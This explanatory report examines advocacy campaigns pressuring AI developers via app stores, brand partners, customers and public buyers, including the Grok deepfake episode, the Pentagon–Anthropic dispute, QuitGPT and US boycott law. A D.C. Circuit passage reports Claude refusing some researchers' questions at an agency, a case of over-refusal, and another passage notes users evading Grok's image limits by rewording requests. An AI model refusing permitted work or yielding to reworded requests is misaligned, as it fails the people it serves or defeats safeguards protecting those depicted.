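On 9 January, Senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple asked to pull X and Grok apps over ‘sickening content generation’*, they asked the companies to enforce their existing terms of service until a full investigation was over. The letter had no legal force, though senators can hold hearings and write laws.

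X had already made its first change by then. MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026) reports that Grok appeared to have stopped making images in reply to posts from people who did not pay for X. Paying users could still get images this way.

Advocacy groups wrote to Apple and Google on 14 January. UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations* (2026) is the letter to Apple, and its signatories include the National Organization for Women, the Consumer Federation of America and The Midas Project. They demanded that Apple remove both apps and cited three of its rules:

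- Apps must obey the law wherever they are available.
- Apps may not host or generate overtly sexual or pornographic material.
- Apps that carry users' content may not end up serving mainly to bully people or to objectify real people.

The groups also dismissed the new limit on free accounts, because X had at least a million paying subscribers and would now be charging for the abuse. They quoted as evidence an apology that Grok had written for an image of two young girls, but this shows little about what xAI knew, because a chatbot will write an apology when a user asks for one.

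### What Apple did in private

Apple replied privately to the senators on 30 January, and NBC News obtained the letter in April. Until then, the campaign seemed to have failed, because neither Apple nor Google had answered publicly and both apps had stayed in the stores. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* gives the main points.

Apple told the senators that it had contacted the teams behind both apps after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage. It found that both broke its rules and demanded a plan for better content moderation. It rejected the first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". When the developers tried again, Apple decided that X had largely fixed its violations but that Grok had not, so it rejected Grok a second time and warned that it might remove the app. Apple approved a later version after more changes.

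xAI announced measures that limited image editing to paying subscribers, restricted the editing of pictures of real people and blocked image generation in some countries. NBC News found that users could still evade some of the limits by rewording a request. X responded that it strictly prohibits non-consensual deepfakes and monitors attempts to evade its safeguards, according to *Apple Accuses Elon Musk's X App Of 'Still' Making Non-Consensual Deepfakes* (Kanchwala, 2026).

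Apple's letter is good evidence that a store can make a developer change a product, because it describes two refusals and the fixes that followed. It is weaker evidence that the advocates influenced Apple. Apple credited complaints and news coverage in general, and the published accounts don't date its first message to xAI, so the 28 groups may have written before or after it. Apple also wanted to show three senators that it had acted.

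Regulators probably also deserve some of the credit. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, and 35 attorneys general wrote to the company later that month. According to Business Today's *Apple, Google pull ‘nudify’ apps after probe finds platforms profited*, xAI also faced the threat of a ban in Britain. The country-by-country blocking looks more like a response to governments than to Apple, whose content rules apply everywhere.

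Much less is known about Google. It published no reply to the senators, and no letter like Apple's has come to light.

By April the Grok app had improved. Its iPhone and Android versions both refused when the Tech Transparency Project asked them to undress women in photos. But when the researchers tried Uncensored AI, an app that a developer in Tokyo had built on xAI's model, it produced an image of a woman naked from the waist up. The developer said he had not known Grok could do this and tightened his settings. Apple's threat had changed xAI's own app, but not necessarily the model that xAI sold to other companies. A campaign that wants a safeguard to cover every user has to ask for it in the model, or in the terms on which the AI developer sells access.

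### Asking attorneys general to act

On 19 May 2026 UltraViolet and its allies turned to state and territory attorneys general. In a letter to the National Association of Attorneys General, 54 groups (55 according to EPIC, a signatory) asked them to take legal action against Apple and Google. The groups argued that warnings had failed and that both companies were still earning money from Grok, X and dozens of other apps that could make sexual deepfakes.

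The groups were now lobbying officials about the stores' conduct rather than pressing the stores directly. Their follow-up letter, which UltraViolet says carried the names of more than 12,000 people, had the same aim. Sherman argues that real accountability has to come from outside the industry. She reports that Virginia and Oregon recently sued xAI's parent, SpaceX, over Grok's sexualised images. Those suits are against the developer, so they don't meet the groups' request for action against the stores.

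Another senator, Ossoff, had tried a milder approach, asking Apple in a letter of 1 April how many people it employs to find nudify apps, how many user reports it receives and how often it acts on them (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). Campaigners could ask the same questions, since the answers would show whether Apple has a problem with its rules or with its staffing.

### The nudify apps

Most of the evidence in the May letter concerned small nudify apps rather than Grok, though people often group them together. The Tech Transparency Project left Grok out of its April count because Grok had passed its test. The table shows what investigators found in 2026 and how the stores responded.

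| Month | Who looked | What they found | What the stores removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Tech Transparency Project | 47 apps at Apple, 55 at Google | Apple 28, Google 31, some restored later |
| April | Tech Transparency Project | 18 apps at Apple, 20 at Google | Apple 15, Google 7 |
| July | San Francisco's city attorney | 13 apps | Apple removed several |
| October | Tech Transparency Project | 135 apps | Both removed some |
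| November | Wired | A network of over 400 apps and websites | Apple removed 19 apps |

The January counts come from *TTP Report* (2026), a press notice from Campaign for Accountability, the nonprofit that runs the project. Press reports of "more than 100 apps" add the two stores' counts together. According to Android Authority's *Google and Apple hosted dozens of AI "nudify" apps despite platform policies*, 38 apps were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps.

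Reports of how many apps Apple removed in January range from 25 to 28, and the table uses Apple's own figure. Arora (2026) reports in *AI “Nudify” apps are still slipping through Google and Apple’s app stores* that Apple restored two apps after their developers changed them. UltraViolet says Google reinstated many of the 31 apps it had taken down.

Reinstating an app isn't always a failure of enforcement. Two apps that had produced nudes in January produced only images of women in bikinis by April. The Tech Transparency Project thought these images still broke Google's ban on apps that objectify people. The lawyer for a third app, Reface, said Google had investigated the app and found it fully compliant. Campaigns that count app removals should therefore retest any apps that are reinstated.

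The count rose from 38 listings in April to 135 apps in October, but the researchers searched more widely the second time, so the rise doesn't show that the problem grew. They used 14 search terms, up from seven, including ordinary ones such as "AI photo editor", and tested the first 15 results instead of the first 10. They used accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, and every account could download dozens of the apps, with or without parental controls. When the stores removed apps, the copies on the test phones kept working.

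Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) puts the October apps' combined revenue at $3.9 billion. Sherman attributes that sum to Apple and Google, but the apps themselves earned it. If all the sales went through the stores, their usual share would be between $0.6 billion and $1.2 billion. Much of that probably came from people editing ordinary photos or videos. It is still far more than $37 million, so the stores would lose substantial revenue if they removed every app that could be misused, though not if they removed any single one.

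In June, Apple warned that it could remove apps that had no plan for dealing with content violations, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). Apple had demanded such a plan from X and Grok in January. In October, it explicitly banned nonconsensual intimate imagery and tightened its rules on features that developers hide during review.

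Several parties could claim credit for the October change. It came three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked Apple for comment and three months after San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent both stores cease-and-desist letters (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Apple says its rules had long banned nudify apps (Digital Trends, *Apple is tightening App Store rules to stop AI apps*). If so, the new wording matters less than whether Apple catches more of these apps.

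*Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes apps that posed as innocent tools and revealed a deepfake feature only after installation. A store reviews what a developer shows it, so enforcing a rule about hidden behaviour requires testing apps repeatedly after approval. AI safety campaigners would face the same difficulty, since a developer can change the model behind an app without submitting a new version.

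### Disney and OpenAI

Well-known brands can give a developer the trust of their fans, which an app store can't. On 11 December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for three years. Users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, could then make short videos with characters such as Mickey Mouse or Darth Vader, but not with actors' faces or voices. Disney also said it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI, use its models to build new products and give ChatGPT to employees. The deal would have made Disney a distributor, an investor and a customer.

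The children's advocacy group Fairplay objected the same day. Its director, Josh Golin, accused Disney of helping to lure young children to a platform that OpenAI says they may not use (*Disney betrays kids with OpenAI deal, child advocacy group says*, 2025). The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, told its members that Disney, by making the deal, appeared to approve of what the union called OpenAI's theft of their work. The union said it would meet Disney to find out more.

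Fairplay's statement condemned the deal but made no specific request of Disney. That was a missed opportunity, because Disney had not yet signed the final contracts. The announcement promised "age-appropriate policies and other reasonable controls", and a campaign could have asked Disney to write specific controls into the contracts, such as an age check or an outside test of whether Sora would put Disney's characters into violent or sexual scenes.

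The partnership ended on 24 March 2026, when OpenAI said it would close Sora. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to simplify its range of products, six months after launching the Sora app. That explanation doesn't mention children's safety or writers' rights. The critics got the result they wanted, but the evidence suggests that OpenAI made a business decision, and Disney doesn't appear to have used its leverage.

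Disney may not have had much leverage over OpenAI. Its planned $1 billion investment was less than 1% of the $110 billion that larger investors had announced for OpenAI in February. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI would pay for the use of Disney's characters entirely in warrants, which are rights to buy its shares. Disney would therefore have earned more from the licence if OpenAI's value rose, so it had a reason to avoid a public quarrel.

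### Mattel and OpenAI

Mattel, the maker of Barbie and Hot Wheels, announced a partnership with OpenAI in June 2025 and expected to reveal a first product that year. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called on Mattel to promise immediately not to put AI into children's toys. The group argued that a toy that talks like a person could harm children's social development.

Mattel did not make that promise. It said its first product would be for families and older customers, and noted that OpenAI does not intend its developer tools for users under 13. In December 2025, Mattel confirmed that the product would not come out that year.

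The delay is hard to interpret. Mattel lost little by waiting and had a strong reason to be careful, because parents can easily buy another toy. But OpenAI's age limit already ruled out most of Mattel's customers, and products often run late. Another toy had also just caused alarm. In November 2025 testers at the consumer group PIRG got FoloToy's AI teddy bear to discuss sexual subjects, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models.

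In that case the developer disciplined the company that used its model, the reverse of a partner campaign. This fits the balance of power between them, since OpenAI can replace a toymaker far more easily than a toymaker can replace OpenAI's models. A toymaker can still decide which ages a product is for, or drop it. Campaigns aimed at brands are therefore better suited to demands about the branded product than to demands about how a developer trains or tests its models.

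### Whether stores should decide which AI people can use

A person can find Grok's images abusive and still object to asking app stores to act against them. Apple and Google are unelected, already control which apps most people can install, and profit from AI products that compete with Grok. If campaigners encourage them to judge AI systems, other groups will pressure them in the same way for other purposes. The removal of the immigration-reporting apps shows that a government can already do this.

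This worry is more serious because Apple prohibits content that is "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" or "just plain creepy", terms a reviewer could apply to almost any chatbot.

Defenders of the campaign reply that enforcing an existing rule evenly gives the stores no new power. Apple said in 2021 that it was rejecting about 40,000 submissions a week, and it removes nudify apps made by little-known developers. Tolerating the same feature in Grok would give a privilege to a large developer with a famous owner, and would also be a decision about what the public may use.

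This reply is convincing for Grok's undressing feature, which was specific, probably illegal in many places and against rules that Apple applied to others. It is less convincing for the demand to remove X altogether. Apple approved X once it had mostly fixed the problem, but kept pressure on Grok, which was more proportionate than what the senators and the 28 groups had asked for.

The same argument wouldn't support asking a store to remove a chatbot because its developer had skipped a safety test or published no safety framework. The stores' rules cover apps rather than how a company trains its models. A store that enforced such a demand would be taking on a new power, and campaigners would have to argue openly that it should have that power.

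Because of Apple's secrecy, xAI's users couldn't tell from January to April that their app was at risk, and xAI's critics couldn't check whether Apple was treating xAI like any other developer. Campaigners could ask app stores to publish a short notice after each major case, naming the rule, the change they required and the reason they approved the app again. A notice would take little work, and Apple has already written one for three senators.

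## Business and government customers

An app store controls a developer's access to the public, but some developers sell mainly to organisations. The News International's *AI rivalry* reports that businesses bring in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and many of them can cut back or stop with little or no notice. Anthropic must still pay its three big cloud providers for capacity that its customers no longer want.

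Anthropic's bills for the year to September 2027 are slightly larger than a year's revenue at its recent pace. If it lost a tenth of that revenue, it would have nearly $7 billion less to pay roughly the same bills, whereas losing a supplier would also end that supplier's charges.

Customers also have less to lose than suppliers. Amazon would risk a huge contract and a stake worth hundreds of billions of dollars if it acted against Anthropic. A bank that switches from Claude to a competing model mostly loses staff time. However, the competing developer may be no more careful than Anthropic.

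Customers, unlike suppliers, gain leverage when computing capacity is plentiful. While Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, it can give a departing customer's capacity to another. Once there is a glut, the departure leaves machines unused, and they still cost money. Much of the capacity Anthropic has ordered will arrive from 2027 onwards, so a customer campaign that would fail now might work in 2028.

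A campaign also needs large customers. An organisation that spends $10 million a year with Anthropic pays as much as 42,000 people spending $20 a month, but that is only about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue. The five largest customers matter far more, but Anthropic hasn't named them.

### Finding the accounts and the renewal dates

Developers like to publish success stories about well-known customers, and the customers often mention the same projects to their own investors. Software companies also publish lists of "subprocessors", the outside firms that handle their customers' data. A company that lists OpenAI or Anthropic is probably building a product on that developer's models, though the list won't show how much the company spends.

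Public bodies disclose more about their contracts than businesses do. Tender notices, board minutes and spending databases may give the price, the end date and any options to extend, and a public-records request can sometimes produce the contract itself. These records may not name the AI developer, though, because many agencies buy models through a cloud provider or a reseller. The Pentagon first got its special version of Claude through other companies' platforms, so a search for payments to Anthropic would have missed some of that use.

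Contract renewal is a good time to ask for new terms because the customer has to make a decision anyway and competitors are offering discounts. But a large organisation may spend months comparing suppliers, so a campaign that waits for the renewal date will probably be too late. It should approach the people who write the requirements before they invite bids.

The same opportunity arises mid-contract when a customer wants to expand its use of a product. The Pentagon made its demands of Anthropic when it wanted to put Claude on a new platform, nearly two years before their agreement was due to end.

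### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

The strongest recent customer pressure on an AI developer came from the US government, which wanted Anthropic to remove safety limits. Advocates did not start or run this effort.

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without human oversight.

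That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that a private company should have no veto over lawful military operations.

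Anthropic had no practical way to enforce the written restrictions. It can't see what the military asks Claude to do, and it can't change or shut down a model already running on military systems.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

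### The orders of 27 February

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave six months to the Pentagon and other agencies that needed time to replace it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Read literally, Hegseth's order forced Amazon, Google and Microsoft to choose between the Pentagon and a customer that was promising them hundreds of billions of dollars. The judge in California later called it a "secondary boycott", meaning pressure on other companies to stop dealing with the target. Partner campaigns also apply this kind of pressure, but a nonprofit has no defence contracts to withhold.

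The law that Hegseth used, Section 3252 of Title 10 (the part of US law that covers the military), only lets him exclude a risky supplier from sensitive national-security systems. It doesn't let him stop other agencies from buying Claude or tell contractors what to use in unrelated work. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that he had no legal basis for the wider ban.

### How customers and investors reacted

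Federal agencies obeyed quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and State Department officials told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible. The Treasury, the health department and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access within about a week. The State Department switched to Anthropic's competitor OpenAI.

Contractors began to check where they used Claude, and many looked for ways to stop using it. One Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Trade associations told the court that companies had ended contracts and frozen partnerships.

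Some of Anthropic's investors tried to calm the dispute because they feared it would scare off business customers before the company's planned share sale. In a letter on 4 March, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Nvidia, Apple and OpenAI, said it was concerned that the Pentagon might use the designation in a dispute over a purchase, but didn't name Anthropic. One of OpenAI's national-security staff said the same day that OpenAI, which had just signed its own Pentagon deal, was trying to get the designation removed.

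Anthropic's competitors had a reason to defend it rather than welcome its trouble, because any company that sells to the government could be the next to receive such a label. A campaign aimed at one developer's partners could unite the industry in the same way if other companies think they will be next.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. The second was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

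| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or manipulate the technology |
| What the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from | National-security systems | Pentagon contracts and subcontracts |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
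| First ruling | Blocked the government's orders on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism of the government. She noted that the Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic until 2 March, after both public orders. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the official who had written the risk assessment emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

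The D.C. Circuit's majority reviewed the same events and found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public statements, had prompted the designation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse a task during a military operation and cost lives. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer some researchers' questions at another agency. That agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. The majority held that a supplier could be a risk under FASCSA without intending harm, while the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

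The majority's reasoning could affect partner campaigns. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the government may now be able to use FASCSA against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. If campaigners persuaded a cloud provider to add contract limits on military uses of AI, the government could treat those limits as a risk too.

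In practice, contractors face a narrower restriction than the one Hegseth originally ordered. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says a contractor has to remove Claude from its Pentagon work only when a contracting officer tells it to in writing. The California injunction still blocks the broader measures.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. By 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

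### What the pressure achieved

Anthropic kept both restrictions. Its revenue run rate, which projects a year's revenue from current sales, rose from $14 billion in February to about $19 billion in early March and over $30 billion in April.

Anthropic has said that government contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue, or under $140 million a year at February's rate. By April, its annual revenue rate had grown by more than 100 times that amount. The government therefore had very little leverage as a customer. Anthropic was far more worried about its other customers, and told the court that the full restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

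The growth doesn't show that Anthropic would have survived such restrictions unharmed. The California injunction came less than four weeks after Hegseth's order, so many companies never had to choose between Claude and their military contracts. Claude was also improving and attracting publicity, and nobody knows how much faster sales might have grown without the dispute. In its October prospectus, Anthropic still warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

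The Pentagon got more from ordinary bargaining than from its ultimatum. Anthropic had offered to give up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, but after the threat it conceded nothing more and went to court. Even a large customer has trouble threatening to leave a developer it depends on, and the Pentagon's threat was less believable because it still wanted Anthropic's product. By mid-April, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

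The pressure may have had more effect on other developers. OpenAI, Google and xAI all accepted terms based on lawful use, and they could see what had happened to the company that refused. They also wanted the business, so the pressure may not have been their main reason.

Campaigners can't copy most of this, because they can't designate a supplier or cancel a contractor's government work. But they can learn from how customers behaved in the first few days, when companies worried about their own legal position before anyone had explained what the order required. A campaigner with documented evidence that a developer's product creates a legal or security problem for its users could take it to those users' lawyers and expect them to read it. A general complaint about the developer's character would probably get less attention.

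### QuitGPT

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the orders against Anthropic, and many of its consumers were angry. They could join QuitGPT, a boycott that activists in their teens and twenties had started in late January, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. The activists objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political fund supporting Trump, and that the immigration agency was using a hiring tool built on OpenAI's technology.

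The campaign's published totals rose quickly, but the organisers didn't always count the same thing.

| Total claimed | What it included |
|---|---|
| 17,000 | People who signed on the website to say that they had cancelled or would cancel |
| 700,000 | People who had "committed to the boycott", according to the website |
| 2.5 million | Cancellations, pledges to stop using ChatGPT, and shares on social media |
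| 4.5 million | People who had joined through social media or the petition |

The first figure comes from TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The second comes from Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*, which adds that only tens of thousands of people had signed up to quit their subscriptions. The website's total passed 1.5 million around the time of the Pentagon deal. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reported a total of 2.5 million in early March. The organisers claimed 4.5 million in a later interview, *Raving Against the Machine*.

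TechRounder found that the website described its figure of 2.5 million as an estimate based on signatures, social media shares and app data. A commenter in the forum discussion *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* noted that visitors could tick several boxes, only one of which meant a cancelled subscription. The totals therefore show how far the campaign's message spread and that many people were willing to be associated with it, but not how much business OpenAI lost.

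The commenter also asked whether somebody who doesn't pay for ChatGPT helps OpenAI by leaving, since free users cost it money to serve. Losing a free user does immediately lower OpenAI's computing bill, but that person might later have subscribed, and a falling audience could worry investors.

App data comes closer to measuring behaviour. Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026), a post from the data company Sensor Tower, reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February, to nearly four times the previous day's total. A typical daily change was about 9%, according to Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026). The rise shows a real reaction, but outsiders can't convert the percentage into a number of people without knowing how many uninstalls happen on a normal day. Deleting the app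 also doesn't cancel a subscription.

eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that the contract changes promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, included a statement that its systems would not be used for domestic surveillance of US citizens. QuitGPT can reasonably claim a part in this, along with OpenAI's employees and the thousands of people who left one-star reviews without necessarily having heard of the campaign. Altman kept the deal itself, though.

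The boycott is hard to see in ChatGPT's total audience. The service had nearly 900 million weekly users in December 2025 and more than 900 million in early March, though the March count may predate many of the departures. Even if all 2.5 million participants had been weekly users and had quit permanently, the audience would have shrunk by less than 0.3%.

QuitGPT's organisers estimate that they directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations. At $20 a month, that would cost OpenAI about $48 million a year, roughly as much as losing five business customers that each spend $10 million a year. Persuading five such customers to leave isn't easy, but it could be done without a viral Instagram post like QuitGPT's, which drew more than 36 million views.

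Some of the organisers' original complaints remain. The organisers have since started QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign that asks politicians to refuse money from a political fund Brockman supports. It treats his donations as a problem for voters as much as for OpenAI's customers.

### When customers want less monitoring

Businesses also put pressure on developers for their own reasons. In September 2026 The Information reported that Palantir, Nvidia and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton might restrict or stop their use of advanced models unless Anthropic and OpenAI guaranteed not to misuse the three companies' intellectual property. The report relied on people familiar with the matter, and NDTV carried Reuters' summary of it.

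The three companies had gone about it differently:

- Palantir wanted an irrevocable promise that Anthropic would keep none of its customers' data, before it offered Anthropic's models through its own software.
- Nvidia gave Anthropic's models only less sensitive tasks and used its own Nemotron models for internal work.
- Booz Allen had banned employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for its proprietary cybersecurity work.

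The complaint against Anthropic began with a change in June, when the company gave itself the right to keep, for 30 days, records of how customers used its Fable model. Anthropic said it needed the records to guard against complex new attacks. Both developers said they don't train on business customers' data unless those customers agree.

The report describes customers changing their own behaviour, but no concession from either developer. It still shows why business customers can be effective. Each company knew which term it disliked and could keep sensitive work away from the model until that term changed, without ending the contract. The companies also had an alternative, because Microsoft was already offering isolated cloud systems to customers with the same worry.

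But a safety campaigner might not want developers to delete every customer record immediately, because that would make it harder to notice somebody using a model to plan a cyberattack. Although customers have good commercial reasons to want secrecy, it can conflict with monitoring that protects everyone else. A campaign that works with business customers should first decide how to handle this conflict. It might ask for records that only a small security team can open and that the developer can't use for training.

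### Asking public bodies not to buy Grok

In August 2025, Public Citizen and other advocacy groups wrote to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets rules for how agencies buy and use AI, and asked it to keep Grok out of the federal government. Grok had recently praised Hitler in public posts, and the groups argued that it failed the administration's own requirement for accurate and neutral AI.

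The government went ahead, and in September its central purchasing agency agreed to offer Grok to federal agencies for 18 months at 42 cents per agency. Hegseth announced in January 2026 that the Pentagon would put Grok on its internal network, while regulators in several countries were investigating sexual images Grok had made. The coalition wrote again at the start of February and asked for an immediate suspension.

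No suspension followed. By June, within a year of advocates pressing agencies to reject Grok, the Justice Department was defending it as important to national security and citing the Pentagon's use of it as a reason to protect xAI from the NAACP's pollution lawsuit.

The groups had a good argument because it relied on the government's own rule, but they had no way to punish a refusal. The officials who received the letters weren't accountable to the groups' members, and Musk had political influence that the groups lacked. xAI charged each agency only 42 cents, so it wouldn't have missed the money either. It was probably more interested in making federal employees dependent on Grok before the price went up.

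That low price ends in March 2027, which gives the groups another opportunity. Officials at each agency will then have to decide whether Grok is worth paying for and justify the expense. A campaign could give them test results for the tasks their agency does, which would be more useful to them than another letter to the White House.

Universities, school districts and hospitals may be easier to persuade. Their students, staff and patients can attend meetings and complain in person, as students at Arizona State did over eggs. One university is a small account for a developer, but many universities buy software through a shared purchasing group, so a single negotiation can set the terms for dozens. The group could ask for the right to end the contract without penalty if the developer breaks its published safety framework. A developer that intends to follow its framework would lose little by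 agreeing.

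## What the law protects and forbids

A nonprofit in the United States may publicly urge a private hospital not to renew its contract with Anthropic. A union that called the hospital's technicians out on strike for the same purpose would probably break federal law, and rival hospitals that agreed with each other to drop Anthropic could face an antitrust case. This section describes the law in general terms and is not legal advice.

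### Advocacy groups and consumers

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government, including its courts, from punishing most speech. The main case on boycotts is the Supreme Court's *National Association for the Advancement of Colored People v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982). In 1966 Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, and the surrounding county gave white officials a list of demands for racial equality. When the officials did not meet the demands, several hundred people at a local NAACP meeting voted to boycott the area's white merchants.

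This boycott was close to a partner campaign, because the trial judge found that its main aim was to make the merchants put pressure on local government. He held 130 defendants liable for all the merchants' losses over seven years, and the judgment came to about $1.25 million with legal fees. He relied on state rules against secondary boycotts, restraint of trade and malicious interference with a business. Mississippi's highest court upheld liability only for malicious interference, reasoning that violence and threats by some boycotters made the whole boycott unlawful.

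The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment. It held that the First Amendment protects the nonviolent parts of such a boycott, including picketing, speeches and reading out the names of people who kept shopping. Speech doesn't lose its protection just because it embarrasses people or pressures them into acting.

People who use violence are liable only for the losses the violence caused. If a store lost $100,000 because customers chose to stay away and $2,000 because violence frightened others off, it could recover only the $2,000. Members of a group aren't liable for one another's crimes unless the group itself had unlawful aims and the member specifically intended to further them.

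A developer's lawyer would try to argue that the case doesn't cover AI campaigns. The boycotters wanted rights the Constitution guarantees, while AI campaigners want safety tests or contract clauses. The boycotters also weren't competing with the merchants, so a campaign secretly funded by a rival developer would have a weaker claim to protection. The U.S. Supreme Court also left open, in a footnote, how far a narrowly written law could restrict "certain types of secondary pressure". Even so, a peaceful public campaign about AI safety is speech on a public issue, which American courts protect strongly.

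### False claims, contracts and threats

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. A well-known American company often has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. Calling a cloud provider's contract shameful is an opinion, but saying that a developer skipped a particular test in March is a factual claim, and the campaigner should have evidence before publishing it.

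A developer can also sue someone who, without good justification, knowingly persuades a partner to break a contract with it. It is therefore safer to ask a partner not to renew a contract, or to use a right it already has, than to ask it to break the contract. For instance, a campaign could ask SpaceX to end its contract with Anthropic once SpaceX's right to leave at short notice begins.

Greenpeace's dispute with Energy Transfer, the company behind the Dakota Access oil pipeline, shows how expensive these claims can become. In March 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered three Greenpeace organisations to pay more than $660 million for defamation, interference with business and other wrongs. The judge later reduced this to about $345 million. Part of the case concerned pressure on the banks financing the pipeline. Greenpeace International said its only involvement was signing an open letter to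 them, along with hundreds of other groups. Greenpeace denies wrongdoing and has fought the verdict. Few groups campaigning on AI could afford even to defend such a case.

Some states, including California but not North Dakota, have laws to stop lawsuits meant to silence critics. California's lets a defendant ask for an early dismissal and recover its legal costs if the request succeeds.

Threatening a company with bad publicity is generally lawful, while threatening violence is a crime. Since 2023, prosecutors have had to show that the speaker at least consciously ignored a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. Campaigners should never ask a target for money in return for ending a campaign, because that can look like extortion.

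### Unions

Section 8(b)(4) of the National Labor Relations Act bans secondary boycotts by unions. A union may strike against the employer it has a dispute with, but it may not call a strike at another company, or threaten or coerce it, to make it stop doing business with that employer.

Suppose a union of data-centre technicians wanted Anthropic to adopt a safety policy. If the union told its members at Amazon to stop maintaining Anthropic's machines until Amazon dropped Anthropic, Amazon could complain to the federal labour board and sue the union for its losses. A political motive wouldn't protect the union. In 1982, a few months before the Claiborne decision, the Supreme Court ruled against dockworkers who had refused to handle Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan.

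Unions can still make public appeals. In 1988 the Supreme Court allowed a union to hand out leaflets asking shoppers to avoid a whole mall because of a dispute with one construction company. The Communications Workers of America could therefore sign the February 2026 letter to the cloud companies, since it was not calling a strike.

The ban on secondary boycotts covers unions and their agents, so an independent nonprofit can run one that a union can't. If the nonprofit plans the boycott with a union, it risks being treated as the union's agent. A federal judge called the Pentagon's order against Anthropic a secondary boycott, but the judge was describing government pressure, which the ban doesn't cover.

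### Employees

The First Amendment doesn't stop a private company from firing someone for what they say. Employees have to rely on other laws, mainly section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, which protects those who act together over pay, working conditions or similar interests. It covers employees whether or not they have a union, but it doesn't cover supervisors.

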